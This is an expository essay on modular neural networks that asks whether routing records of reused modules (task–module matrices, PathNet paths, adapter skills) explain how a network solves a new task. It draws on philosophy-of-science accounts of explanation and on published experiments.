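# Can modular networks explain a new solution by showing which learned modules it reuses?

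## What is a modular network, and what does it mean to reuse a module?

A modular neural network consists of separable parts, called modules, and a rule for choosing and combining them. It can run different modules on different problems, whereas an ordinary network runs all of its parts on every input. Engineers have built modular networks since the early 1990s, mostly for practical reasons. Such networks can learn new tasks without overwriting old ones and combine existing skills in new ways, and a very large model takes less computation to run if most of it is inactive.

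Because the parts of a modular network switch on separately, anyone with access to the network can list which ones are active on a new task. If those parts were trained on earlier tasks, the list links the new task to the earlier ones, and some researchers hold that it partly explains how the network solves the new task. Judging that claim requires fairly precise definitions, because "module", "task" and especially "reuse" each have several meanings in the literature.

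A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The steps are usually arranged in layers, each working on the numbers produced by the previous layer. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are the network's parameters. Training means running the network on examples and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Engineers can also freeze some parameters so that further training doesn't change them.

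"Task" is a loose term. Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning*, define a task as a dataset of inputs and labels together with a loss. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by acting in an environment, the dataset is replaced by a set of starting situations and the rules for how actions change them. Sorting news articles and playing Pong are both tasks under this definition. Transfer is the effect, good or bad, that training on one task has on learning another. Researchers usually get it by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a lot of data and training it a little more on the new task. But training signals from different tasks can change the same parameters in conflicting ways, and new training can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Modules are one way to address both problems.

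### Modules, routing and aggregation

The survey *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023) divides a modular network into modules, a routing function that selects among them, and an aggregation function that combines the outputs of the selected modules.

A module can be a whole network, a single layer, or an adapter, which is a small addition to a network that has already finished its main training. In LoRA, the common low-rank form of adapter, the original layer multiplies its input by a frozen table of numbers W. The adapter adds a correction V to W, where V is the product of two much thinner tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full correction would need a million new parameters, while two tables of width 16 need 32,000.

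The survey's general definition of modularity requires parts to correspond to functions, with each module specialised for one purpose and reused consistently for it. This correspondence is reasonable to want, but the definition assumes it, when an observer would have to check it. It is safer to define a module by structure alone, as a part with its own parameters that one can switch on, leave out or recombine, and to treat what the module does as an open question.

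Routing gives each module a score, and aggregation uses the scores. In the simplest case the output is a weighted sum,

y = α₁m₁(x) + α₂m₂(x) + … + αₙmₙ(x),

where x is the input, mⱼ is the j-th module and αⱼ its score. Some designs chain the modules instead, so that one module's output is the next one's input. Others average the modules' parameters and run the merged result. For linear modules, averaging parameters and averaging outputs come to the same thing. For the rest they differ, and a module merged in this way never produces an output of its own that anyone could inspect.

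Routing can be fixed or learned. With fixed routing, the designer chooses the modules in advance. For example, the designer might select the dialogue module and the Swahili module for generating dialogue in Swahili. This works when someone knows what the task's parts are. With learned routing, a router, usually a small network itself, computes the scores, and training adjusts it along with the modules.

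Routing may also be hard or soft. Hard routing gives every module a score of 1 or 0. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a mask over the network's blocks, with ones for blocks that stay and zeros for blocks that drop out. Soft routing gives every module a fraction, and the fractions add up to 1. Soft routing is easier to train, because a tiny change in a hard router's parameters usually leaves the selection unchanged. The loss then doesn't change either, so ordinary training has no gradient to use, and researchers have to use evolutionary search, reinforcement learning or smoothed approximations instead. But hard routing is much more convenient for listing the active modules, because under soft routing every module is active to some degree and somebody has to pick a cut-off.

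Networks also differ in the level at which routing happens. A network can choose modules once for a whole task, for each input, or for each token (a word or piece of a word). Only routing by task ties a set of modules directly to a task. With the other two, inputs from the same task may use many different modules, so relating modules to tasks requires counting module use over many inputs. Most networks also choose separately at each layer, so a network that picks one of eight modules at each of four layers has 4,096 possible paths.

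### The task–module matrix

When routing is hard and depends only on the task, one table can record all of it. The table has a row for each task and a column for each module, with a 1 where the task uses the module and a 0 where it does not. Here is the table for an invented system with two language modules and two modules for kinds of work. "Parsing" means marking which words in a sentence depend grammatically on which others.

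| Task | Swahili | Guaraní | Dialogue | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue in Swahili | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parsing in Swahili | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dialogue in Guaraní | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Parsing in Guaraní (new) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new task, parsing in Guaraní, has the row (0, 1, 0, 1). It shares the Guaraní module with dialogue in Guaraní, the parsing module with parsing in Swahili, and no module with dialogue in Swahili. Ruder and colleagues use Guaraní parsing to show why people want to recombine modules. Nobody has the labelled data to train a Guaraní parser directly, but people can train a Guaraní module and a parsing module separately and combine them.

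Some matrices contain no information about how tasks relate. If each task has its own module, the matrix has ones only on its diagonal, and no two rows overlap. If every task uses every module, all the rows are identical. A module that every task uses adds a column of ones, which is also uninformative. With soft routing, the entries are weights between 0 and 1. A network that routes separately at each layer has one matrix per layer.

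### Four families of modular network

**Some networks freeze old parts and add new ones.** After each task, the designer freezes what the network has learned and adds fresh parameters for the next task, connected so that the new part can use the old. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) adds a whole new column of layers each time, while *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) freezes a path through a grid of small modules and resets everything off the path. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) applies the column design to robot arms. Each layer of a new column adds its own computation to a signal from every older column, which first passes through a low-rank adapter and then a gate. Training sets the gate to a number between 0 and 1, and a value near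 0 removes almost all of the older column's signal. Columns are named only by their task, but Kushawaha and colleagues also store a short description of each one. The column for closing a box, for example, has labels such as "reach" and "grasp handle", and a language model uses these to decide which column to run. Each column or frozen path is easy to trace to the one task it was trained on, but a later column takes in signals from the earlier ones, so running it means running them too.

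In an **adapter inventory**, one large pretrained network stays frozen and a store of adapters modifies it. If people train the adapters one at a time, say one on Swahili text and another on parsing, each has an obvious name and origin. Adapters in other inventories have neither, because they are trained together. For example, Ponti and colleagues train a set of adapters over many tasks, jointly with the matrix that allocates adapters to tasks. They call the adapters "skills" but identify them only by number. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) applies the same idea to people. It treats each player as a task and uses a vector for each player to specify which skills are active, for instance the first and the third. The most one can do to trace such a skill is to list all the tasks that used it in training.

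**Neural module networks** answer questions, typically about images, by assembling a small program out of named modules. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "Is there a red shape above a circle?" One module makes a heat map of the red things in the image and another makes a heat map of the circles. A third shifts the circle map upwards, a fourth keeps the overlap, and a fifth checks whether anything is left. A grammatical parser picks the modules and their order. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) replaces the parser with a learned predictor and uses modules with names like "find", "count" and "describe".

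The designers chose all of these names, and some describe their modules more reliably than others. In the system of Hu and colleagues, "and" is a fixed formula that takes the smaller of two heat-map values at each point, so its name is accurate. "Find" contains learned parameters, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that training does not force a module to behave as its name suggests. The modules train together on all the questions, so none of them comes from an earlier task, unless each question counts as a separate task, which Andreas and colleagues suggest is a useful way to think about it.

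Many recent large language models are mixtures of experts. In some or all of their layers, a set of parallel modules called experts replaces a block that every token would otherwise pass through. For each token, a router computes one score per expert, usually with a single multiplication by a learned table, and keeps the k highest. Those k experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router. The other experts do not run (*When Are Experts Misrouted?*, 2026), so they contribute nothing to that token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 256 experts for DeepSeek-V3, 128 for Qwen3 and 384 for Kimi-K2. Routers commonly choose experts for each token, but *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also lists choosing by sequence and by document. Nothing in the design gives an expert a subject speciality, despite the name. Experts are identified by index numbers, and because they all train together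 with the router on the same mixed text, no expert can be traced to a particular earlier task.

### What "reuse" can mean

Suppose a network that learned task A is said to reuse one of its modules for task B. In the strictest sense, this means the network runs the module with the same frozen parameters, as in the column designs. The module then gives the same output for the same input. But its inputs in task B may differ from those in task A, and the rest of the network may use its output differently.

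The report could also mean that B started from A's parameters and trained them further. Ponti and colleagues do this when they adapt to a new task. They infer which skills the task should use and then fine-tune the skills. The function of the fine-tuned module may be nearly the same as the original's or very different, and the matrix has a 1 in that column in both cases.

Finally, people sometimes talk of reuse when a network computes the same thing for A and for B in two modules that share no parameters. This is relearning, and "reuse" is better kept for the other cases, always with a note on whether the parameters were frozen. Relearning still matters when reading a matrix, because two tasks that need the same computation can then have completely different rows. Ruder and colleagues describe one way it can arise in mixtures of experts. Designers spread tokens evenly over the experts, so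 a router cannot send all tokens of one kind to the same expert, and several experts may have to learn similar concepts.

### Why learned routing is under-constrained

Ruder and colleagues call learned routing "crucially under-constrained" because there are several reasonable ways to divide a task into parts. For example, suppose a network has two modules and adds the outputs of the active ones. Task A needs some function f, and task B needs f + g. One solution puts f in module 1 and g in module 2. The matrix rows are then (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, so B appears to build on A. Another solution puts f in module 1 and f + g in module 2. The rows are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the tasks appear unrelated. If one module can represent f + g, both networks give the same outputs on every input. The loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for both matrices, however much data there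 is on the two tasks.

Something other than the data therefore has to determine how the modules divide the work, and part of it is luck. Modules start with random parameters and no function, so the router's early choices are arbitrary, and a module that happens to receive more inputs early on also gets more training. If nothing corrects this, it can lead to module collapse, where a few modules do everything and the rest never learn. Designers can avoid the problem by fixing the routing if they know the right division in advance. Otherwise they add other pressures to training, such as a preference for sparse matrices or a penalty for uneven use. Mixtures of experts use a pressure of this kind to spread tokens evenly, because the experts sit on different chips and engineers want to keep all the chips busy. Which expert handles a token can therefore depend partly on how the hardware divides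 up the work.

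## Why might a list of reused modules count as an explanation?

Since the loss does not settle how modules divide the work, a task–module matrix can make two tasks look related or unrelated partly by luck. Researchers still use such matrices to understand networks. Written out in full, the argument behind this practice goes roughly as follows:

1. People already understand the earlier tasks.
2. Training on those tasks produced modules, and people know what each module does.
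3. On the new task, the network uses some of the same modules.
4. So people already know part of how the network solves the new task.

The usage record supports only step 3. Step 2 needs separate evidence because it doesn't follow from step 1. Someone can know exactly what parsing Swahili involves without knowing which part of the work each of two modules does. Comparing tasks helps a little. If two tasks share only module A, then A presumably does whatever the tasks have in common, but the network may not have put the common part into a single module.

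Some published claims need less of the argument than others. Ponti, Sordoni and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Parameter-efficient Modules for Task-level Generalisation*, conclude that modularity helps people interpret a network by "inferring explicit relationships between tasks according to the skills they share". They read their matrix as a hierarchy. A task whose skills include all of another task's skills counts as more complex, and tasks with the same skills belong to the same group. This claim about how tasks relate needs much less than step 4. They also concede that nobody can fully interpret the individual skills, and that skills with different parameters may compute the same function, so they don't claim step 2 for their own network.

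In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) describe a game-playing agent that can call on an earlier skill only through a verbal instruction such as "Get blue". For this reason, they write that it "can always provide a human-interpretable description of its choices". Scardapane and colleagues make the broadest claim, that plots of routing decisions "almost always provide valuable insights into the predictions" of a network. They add that the field lacks principled benchmarks for analysing such plots, which makes it hard to know how valuable the insights are.

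A more modest view is that locating a skill is only the first step in explaining it. Neuroscientists have linked language use, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular regions of the brain. These links often give little direct insight into how a region works, but they make follow-up research much easier. If networks are similar, learning that a new task uses the parsing module would narrow the search for an explanation without supplying one. Even so, an engineer who wants to remove an unwanted ability may only need to know which module to switch off.

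### An example with four modules

Suppose a network has four modules that each operate on a number. A doubles it, B adds 3, C changes its sign and D squares it. Three earlier tasks use two modules each, and a new task uses three.

| Task | A (double) | B (add 3) | C (change sign) | D (square) | Overlap with new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
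| Task 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| New task | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |

The overlap between two tasks is the number of modules they both use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Task 1 and the new task share A and B, and together they use A, B and D, so their overlap is 2/3. Task 2 and the new task share only A, and together they use all four modules, so their overlap is 1/4. Task 3 shares B and D with the new task, and their overlap is also 2/3. On this measure, the new task resembles tasks 1 and 3 equally, and task 2 much less.

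These scores mean little without a baseline. In an inventory of four modules, a task that uses three must share at least one with any task that uses two. Task 2's score of 1/4 is therefore the lowest possible, and it isn't evidence of any relation. If the network had picked its three modules at random, the new task would have scored 2/3 with task 1 half the time, and with both task 1 and task 3 a quarter of the time. Such coincidences are rarer when the inventory is large and each task uses a small part of it.

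If the modules run one after another, someone who has a perfect list and knows exactly what each module does still can't work out what the network computes, because the list doesn't give their order. Suppose the list is {A, B, D}, and the three modules double a number, add 3 and square it. Starting from 1, the network gets 25 if it doubles, adds 3 and then squares, but 5 if it squares, doubles and then adds 3. All six possible orders give different answers: 5, 7, 8, 25, 32 and 64.

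Order is less of a problem in some designs. Ponti and colleagues average the parameters of the active skills within each layer, so those skills have no order. But someone who knows what each skill does alone may still not know what their average does.

The list also omits the values that pass between the modules. In a real network, B would be a set of parameters trained on examples to add 3, not a formula. If the earlier tasks only gave it numbers up to 20, nobody knows what it will do with 400, which it receives when D squares 20.

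The list also omits parameters trained specifically for the new task, such as a last layer that turns the modules' output into an answer. Networks often have such parameters, and the solution may depend mostly on them. If engineers fine-tuned the old modules on the new task, the list doesn't show how much those modules changed.

Finally, the list doesn't describe how a module works inside. "Doubles a number" describes what A does, but A could do this by adding the number to itself or by looking up the answer in a memorised table. The two methods give the same results except on inputs that aren't in the table.

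### Relating the new to the familiar

The list is appealing in large part because it connects an unknown solution with something people already know. Philosophers of science have argued at length about whether explanation works this way. They mostly had physics in mind, but their objections apply fairly directly to networks.

Later writers tend to start from the account in Hempel and Oppenheim's *The Logic of Explanation* (1948), which treats an explanation as an argument. The premises include at least one general law and usually some particular conditions, and the conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The premises must be testable and true, and the conclusion must follow logically from them.

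Hempel and Oppenheim argue that an explanation doesn't have to use familiar ideas. Physicists explain the fall of an object, which everyone has seen, by the law of gravitation, which is much less familiar. Familiarity isn't enough either. Some biologists tried to explain living processes by a "vital force", a metaphor that can give people a feeling of understanding. But nobody could test for such a force, and nobody had laws describing how it behaves, so nobody could use it to predict anything.

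A module's label can fail in the same way. Suppose someone calls a module "reasoning" because the tasks that use it seem to need reasoning, and then explains a new solution by saying that the network used its reasoning module. Nobody can check this explanation or derive anything from it. A label is much more useful if it comes with a general statement, such as that the module marks the subject of any English sentence it receives. We can then predict what the module will do with a new sentence and run it to check.

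Hempel and Oppenheim also argue that a resemblance explains something only when combined with general laws. W. S. Jevons had held that pointing out a resemblance can sometimes be an explanation without any laws, as when astronomers explain shooting stars by identifying them with pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim reply that this identity explains the streak of light only if one assumes the laws by which friction produces heat and light. An overlap of 2/3 is a resemblance too, so it explains something about the new solution only if one adds what the shared modules do in general.

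Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, agrees that familiarity is not the same as understanding. Everyone is familiar with refrigerators, he points out, but few people understand why they behave as they do. He then considers a view he finds in the philosopher Michael Scriven, which has almost the same structure as the reuse argument: each person has a "realm of understanding", and explaining something means relating it to what is already in that realm. Friedman objects that physicists explain many things by the behaviour of fundamental particles, although nobody understands why the particles behave as they do.

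If Friedman is right, the reuse argument doesn't need step 1's requirement that people understand the earlier tasks, because something unexplained can still explain other things. A researcher could explain part of the new solution by citing module B without knowing how B works. The researcher would still have to know what B does, just as physicists know the laws that the particles obey.

### Having fewer things to explain

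Friedman's own theory suits the reuse argument best. He holds that scientists understand the world better when they have fewer independent facts to accept as basic. His main example is the behaviour of gases. One law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, another covers how fast it diffuses, and each gas takes a particular amount of heat to warm by one degree. Physicists can derive all three facts from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also account for the orbits of planets and the fall of objects near the earth. Friedman writes that if they had derived only one of these facts, they would simply have replaced one brute fact with another.

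In the four-module example, sharing modules reduces what a person studying the network has to learn from 13 things to 8. If each task had its own private parts, that person would have to learn nine functions (2 + 2 + 2 + 3) and four arrangements, one for each task. With shared modules, there are only four functions and four arrangements to learn. The reduction is proportionally larger for the new task, which would add four things to learn with private parts but adds only its arrangement with shared modules.

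Friedman counts only statements that don't split into independently acceptable pieces, because otherwise anyone could turn four laws into one by joining them with "and". Roughly, two statements are independently acceptable if someone could have good enough grounds for one without having good enough grounds for the other. A law explains its consequences only if adding it to them reduces the number of unsplittable statements needed to express the whole set. Newton's laws meet this condition for the laws of gases, but joining two gas laws with "and" doesn't reduce the number.

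The same trick can happen by accident in a network. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Modules can be polysemantic too. Suppose B adds 3 in task 1 but reverses a number's digits in task 3. The matrix still has one column for B, but "B adds 3 on some inputs and reverses digits on others" is two facts joined by "and", so there are now five functions to learn. The 1 in B's column for the new task doesn't show which function the network is using, so without other evidence, a person who reads it as "adds 3" has an even chance of being wrong.

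Philosophers still dispute Friedman's theory. Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification?*, answer an old objection to it and raise a new one. The count is therefore safer as a measure of one possible benefit of reuse than as a definition of explanation.

### Parts that matter and how they fit together

A module can be active, and have a known function, without contributing anything to the new solution. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, recalls an example that shows why citing such a module doesn't explain the solution. A magician casts a spell on some table salt, and the salt dissolves when somebody puts it in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so one can derive that this salt dissolved from that general truth and the fact about the spell. The derivation looks like the kind that Hempel and Oppenheim wanted, but the spell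 doesn't explain anything, because the salt would have dissolved without it.

Networks contain many parts that contribute little. Räuker and colleagues call a neuron frivolous if it is unimportant to the network, and engineers can remove some of these neurons. A router could send every input of a new task to an equally unimportant module, and that module would still get a 1 in the matrix, like any other reused module.

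The philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation deals with such cases. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that an explanation should let people answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if some factor had been different. If the magician had stayed at home, the salt would still have dissolved, so the spell is irrelevant. For module B, the question is how well the network would do on the new task if somebody silenced B or replaced it with a different module.

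Researchers can't answer these questions from a usage record, which covers only what did happen, but they can use ablation. Räuker and colleagues value ablation because it tests counterfactuals. For example, if a neuron detects dogs and nothing else, and no other neuron detects dogs, then removing it should make an image classifier worse at recognising dogs. They also warn that the effect of disturbing one neuron can vary with the context and with which other neurons are disturbed at the same time. So a single ablation tests a counterfactual about the network in one particular state, and the result may not hold in others.

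A mechanistic explanation requires even more. It describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the behaviour. Friedman's paper opens with an example, which explains why heated water turns to steam. Water consists of molecules in constant motion, and at normal temperatures the forces between them are strong enough to hold them together. Heating makes the molecules move faster, until they have enough energy to overcome these forces and escape as steam. A bare list of modules only names the parts, like the statement that water consists of molecules.

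Hempel and Oppenheim use electric batteries to show why arrangement matters. To work out the voltage of a set of batteries, you need to know how they are wired together as well as the voltage of each one. Two 1.5-volt batteries give 3 volts end to end and 1.5 volts side by side. Hempel and Oppenheim argue that the voltage of the set seems mysterious only to somebody who lacks the wiring diagram or the relevant law, since anyone who has both can predict it. Engineers often have the equivalent of a wiring diagram for a modular network. A neural module network, for example, runs an explicit program that specifies the order of its modules as well as their names. In such cases the list {A, B, D} leaves out information that people already have, and there is no reason for an explanation to omit it.

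### Whether a partial explanation is good enough

A defender of the reuse argument can accept nearly all of this. Step 4 concluded only that people know part of the solution, and people give partial explanations all the time. Kitcher describes an account of partial explanations that Peter Railton developed from Hempel's work. On this account, an everyday explanation gives some information about an ideal one, which includes all its laws. Historians can explain an event by telling a story even if they couldn't turn it into a full derivation. Likewise, "the network parses Guaraní by combining its Guaraní module with its parsing module" could be a sketch that researchers fill in later.

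Hempel and Oppenheim are stricter about sketches. They accept the explanation that a lump of sugar disappeared because somebody put it in hot tea, since the missing parts are easy to supply. They are less satisfied when a critic explains the peculiarities of an artist's work by the artist's neurosis. The neurosis may be a real clue and suggest where to look next, but nobody could have derived the peculiarities from it. A list of modules is like the sugar explanation if the modules have tested functions and a known order, but a list such as "skills 2 and 4" is more like the neurosis explanation.

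Whether something counts as an explanation also depends on what one wants to know. Kitcher describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a why-question always contains a contrast (why this happened rather than that). When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. That is a reasonable answer to the question of why he robbed banks rather than, say, shops, but the priest presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

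Whether a list of reused modules is a good explanation depends on the question. Suppose a network learned to parse Guaraní from far fewer examples than a newly initialised network needed. We can explain the difference by saying that the network already had a Guaraní module and a parsing module, provided those modules helped. But the list doesn't explain why the four-module network turned 1 into 25 rather than 5, because the network would have used modules A, B and D in either case.

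So the defender's reply works, within limits. We can answer some questions about learning and transfer at the level of whole tasks, without looking inside any module. But the reply does not make every list explanatory. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon showed that if any relation can count as relevant, then practically any true statement can explain any other. A defender therefore has to say what makes a given module relevant to the new solution and give evidence for it.

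### Four conditions on the evidence

For a list of reused modules to explain part of a new solution, the evidence should meet four conditions.

1. **The new task depends on the module.** If the network would do just as well without the module, then the module is like the spell on the salt. Researchers have to disturb, remove or replace it to find out.

2. **People know what the module does, and it still does it on the new task.** A module can have a clear function on earlier tasks and a different one now.

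3. **Missing overlap is informative.** In the four-module example, the new task has a 0 in column C, which ought to mean that solving it involves no change of sign. If the network has relearned that operation somewhere else, the 0 is misleading. The same goes for low overlap scores in general, which are evidence of different solutions only if networks tend to reuse a module when they need the same computation again.

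4. **A person can use the result.** Someone who has the list should be able to predict the network's behaviour or find its mistakes better than someone who doesn't. This gets harder as networks grow, and Scardapane and colleagues note that examining each module by hand can take a very long time when there are thousands of them.

If we only want to know which tasks resemble each other, as Ponti and colleagues do, we don't need to know what a shared module does, as long as it does the same thing in both tasks. To explain how the network solves the new task, we also need to know what the module does.

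## What do routing records show about how a new task relates to earlier ones?

A usage record is evidence for only one step of the reuse argument, the claim that the network uses some of its old modules on the new task. That use doesn't by itself show that the tasks are related. When a network has few modules, two unrelated tasks will share some by chance, and some designs run the old modules on every new task. To learn how tasks relate, we have to compare the record with the records unrelated tasks would produce.

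### PathNet

PathNet was an early attempt to let a network search for the modules it would reuse. In the simplest experiment by Fernando and colleagues, each task is to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5s and 6s, in images with heavy speckle. The network has three layers of ten small modules, and a path can use up to three modules in each layer. Each layer adds up the outputs of its active modules and passes the sum on. A separate last layer for each task turns the final sum into an answer. Training goes as follows:

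1. The program draws 64 random paths.
2. It picks two of them, trains each by gradient descent on 50 batches of 16 images, and scores each by the share of those images that it classified correctly.
3. It overwrites the worse path with a copy of the better one and mutates the copy. Each of the nine places in the path has a one-in-nine chance of switching to a nearby module.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, which together make one generation, until the network classifies the training images almost perfectly.
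5. It freezes the modules on the best path and resets all the others to random values.
6. It draws 64 new paths and repeats the search on the second task. A new path may include frozen modules, but training no longer changes them.

Fernando and colleagues found that without resetting the parameters outside the frozen path, PathNet transferred no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The reset also makes the routing record easier to interpret. It leaves only the frozen path with anything learned on the first task, so any overlap between that path and a new one means the new task is reusing what was learned.

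PathNet took 167 generations on average, compared with 195 for a network that learned from scratch and 229 for a fine-tuned one. The paper's main text gives these as times for the second task, but a figure caption gives them as totals for both tasks. The caption is probably right, because the formula for the speed-up also adds the two tasks together. If so, reuse may not account for all of the 28 generations saved over learning from scratch, because PathNet may already have been faster on the first task, when it had nothing to reuse. The comparison networks had one fixed path and no evolution. In later experiments, PathNet beat a fixed path on two of three 3D maze games without any earlier training, so evolving a path can help by itself.

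Fernando and colleagues also counted how many modules from the first path were present in the population of paths at the end of the second task. This overlap did not correlate with the speed-up. They suggest that PathNet adjusts the overlap to what each pair of tasks can benefit from, so pairs can do well with either a lot of overlap or a little. That may be right, but we would see the same lack of correlation if the overlap were mostly accidental and made no difference to speed. Distinguishing these explanations would require an experiment that forces the overlap up or down.

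### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two paths each use three of the ten modules in a layer, chosen at random, each module in the first path has a 3/10 chance of being in the second. The paths therefore share 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 modules per layer on average, or 2.7 over three layers. More generally, if one task uses a modules and another uses b, both chosen at random from the same n, they share ab/n on average.

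About 97% of random pairs of paths share at least one module, so reusing an old module is almost no evidence that a new task is related to an earlier one. An overlap of six or more modules out of nine would be much stronger evidence, since only about 1% of random pairs reach it.

PathNet draws each place in a path independently, so the same module can come up twice, and a random path has only about 2.7 different modules per layer. This lowers the expected overlap between two random paths to about 0.73 modules per layer, or 2.2 in total. Counting over a whole population raises the overlap again, because an old module counts if any of the 64 paths includes it. If the final paths together used eight of a layer's ten modules, they would include on average 2.4 of three randomly chosen old modules. This probably matters most in the last layer, where Fernando and colleagues saw many more modules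 contributing to good paths than in the first. Whether two shared modules is a high count could therefore depend on the layer.

In the version of PathNet that plays Atari games, module reuse can't show how two games relate, even when compared with a baseline. The path from the first game stays active throughout the second, alongside whatever new path evolves, so it is present whether or not the games are related. The overlap between the old and new paths is also skewed, because a fifth of the mutations during the second game are set to bring in a module from the old path.

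In this case, the routing record shows little about whether learning one game helped with another. Fernando and colleagues compared PathNet's average score during training on each game with that of a network that learned only that game. After training on River Raid, PathNet's average was 6.86 times the other network's on Robotank but 0.25 times on Star Gunner, although all three are shooting games and the River Raid path was running in both cases. These figures are probably noisy because they come from the best run of a large search over settings, but they do measure whether one game helped with another.

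### A matrix of tasks and skills

Path overlap compares two tasks at a time. Ponti and colleagues learn a matrix for many tasks at once, together with an inventory of adapters that they call skills. For task i, the network's parameters are

ϑᵢ = ϑ₀ + (zᵢ₁Φ₁ + zᵢ₂Φ₂ + … + zᵢₙΦₙ) / (zᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂ + … + zᵢₙ),

where ϑ₀ stands for the parameters of the pretrained network, Φⱼ for the change that skill j makes to them, and zᵢⱼ for the matrix entry . A task that uses skills 2 and 4 gets ϑ₀ + (Φ₂ + Φ₄)/2. Because of the division, a skill has its full effect on a task that uses no other skill and only a quarter of it on a task that uses four, though the matrix has a 1 in both places.

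During training, the entries are numbers between 0 and 1, with some randomness added, so that gradient descent can adjust them. Ponti and colleagues train the matrix at a higher learning rate than the skills, so that the assignment of skills to tasks is more likely to settle before the skills become general-purpose. They find that nearly all the entries end up very close to 0 or 1. The skills are also used by similar numbers of tasks, so the matrix avoids module collapse.

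The method was tested on CrossFit, a collection of 160 English-language tasks with text as both input and output. The network trained on 120 tasks, another 20 were used to choose settings, and the last 20 were new tasks from which it saw only a few examples. The table compares four kinds of matrix by their average score on the new tasks.

| Matrix | Average score on 20 new tasks |
|---|---|
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 53.9 |
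| A separate adapter for each task | 49.4 |
| One adapter for each of four task types | 43.0 |
| Learned matrix with eight skills | 56.9 |

The learned matrix did best, three points ahead of the shared adapter. The matrix based on human knowledge, which sorted tasks into question answering, text generation, classification and other, and gave each type one adapter, did worst. Similarly, in a grid world where an agent follows written instructions, the network learned faster with its own matrix than with one built from the skills the designers had used to create the levels.

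Ponti and colleagues conclude that tasks can benefit each other in ways that experts don't foresee. This seems plausible, but it makes the matrix harder to use as an explanation. If a matrix can work well without matching the relations that people recognise, good scores don't show that it has captured those relations.

To see which relations the matrix contains, Ponti and colleagues trained a smaller version with four skills and drew the tasks as a tree, grouped by the skills they use. They single out the tasks from GLUE, a well-known set of language tests, most of which they describe as grouped together. These are the skills they report:

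| Task | Question | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 1 |
| SST-2 | Is this film review positive? | 2 |
| MRPC | Do these two sentences mean the same? | 2 |
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2 |
| WNLI | Does it follow, when the answer depends on a pronoun? | 2 |
| QQP | Do these two questions mean the same? | 1 and 2 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 1 and 2 |

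CoLA has a row of its own, which makes sense because it is the only task about grammar. But MRPC and QQP have different rows even though they are almost the same task, and so do RTE and MNLI. SST-2, which doesn't involve comparing sentences, has the same row as RTE. If we read the matrix as a hierarchy, as Ponti and colleagues do, then spotting duplicate questions (QQP) consists of spotting paraphrases (MRPC) plus judging grammar (CoLA). The strangest case is RTE, which also appears in GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE. The tree puts the SuperGLUE version next to CoLA, far from the GLUE version.

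Chance could produce quite a few of the sensible groups. Four skills allow only 16 rows. If 160 tasks were assigned to these rows at random, each task would share its row with about ten others, making nearly 800 pairs of tasks with identical rows. Anyone looking through that many pairs will find some that seem related. A fair test would be to list related tasks beforehand and check whether they share rows more often than other tasks do.

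The tree also shows mostly training tasks, whose rows and skills the network learned together, rather than new tasks. It includes the 20 tasks held out in the main experiment, among them CoLA and the SuperGLUE version of RTE, but Ponti and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the rows for those tasks. Nobody can fully interpret the skills, so "skill 2" is only a name for whatever six of the GLUE tasks have in common.

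### Does the new task's row matter?

To adapt to a new task, this model starts with a random row and trains it along with all the skills. *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022) tests whether the row contributes anything to this adaptation. After training the skills and the matrix as usual, the experiment discards the matrix, averages all the skills into a single adapter, and fine-tunes that adapter on the new task. Average accuracy on a set of held-out language tasks was 67.8% with the averaged skills, 68.0% with a learned row, and 66.0% with one adapter shared by all tasks from the start.

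Choosing skills for the new task therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but learning the matrix during the original training did help. When the experimenters assigned skills at random at that stage and averaged them afterwards, accuracy fell back to 66.0%. They suggest that learned routing reduces interference between the training tasks, which leaves the adapters in a better state to start from. In support, they found that the training signals from different tasks pulled the parameters in more similar directions in a finer-grained version of the model, which has a separate row for each block of an adapter. If they are right, a person who explains a new solution by the skills in its row is pointing to a choice that had little effect on accuracy.

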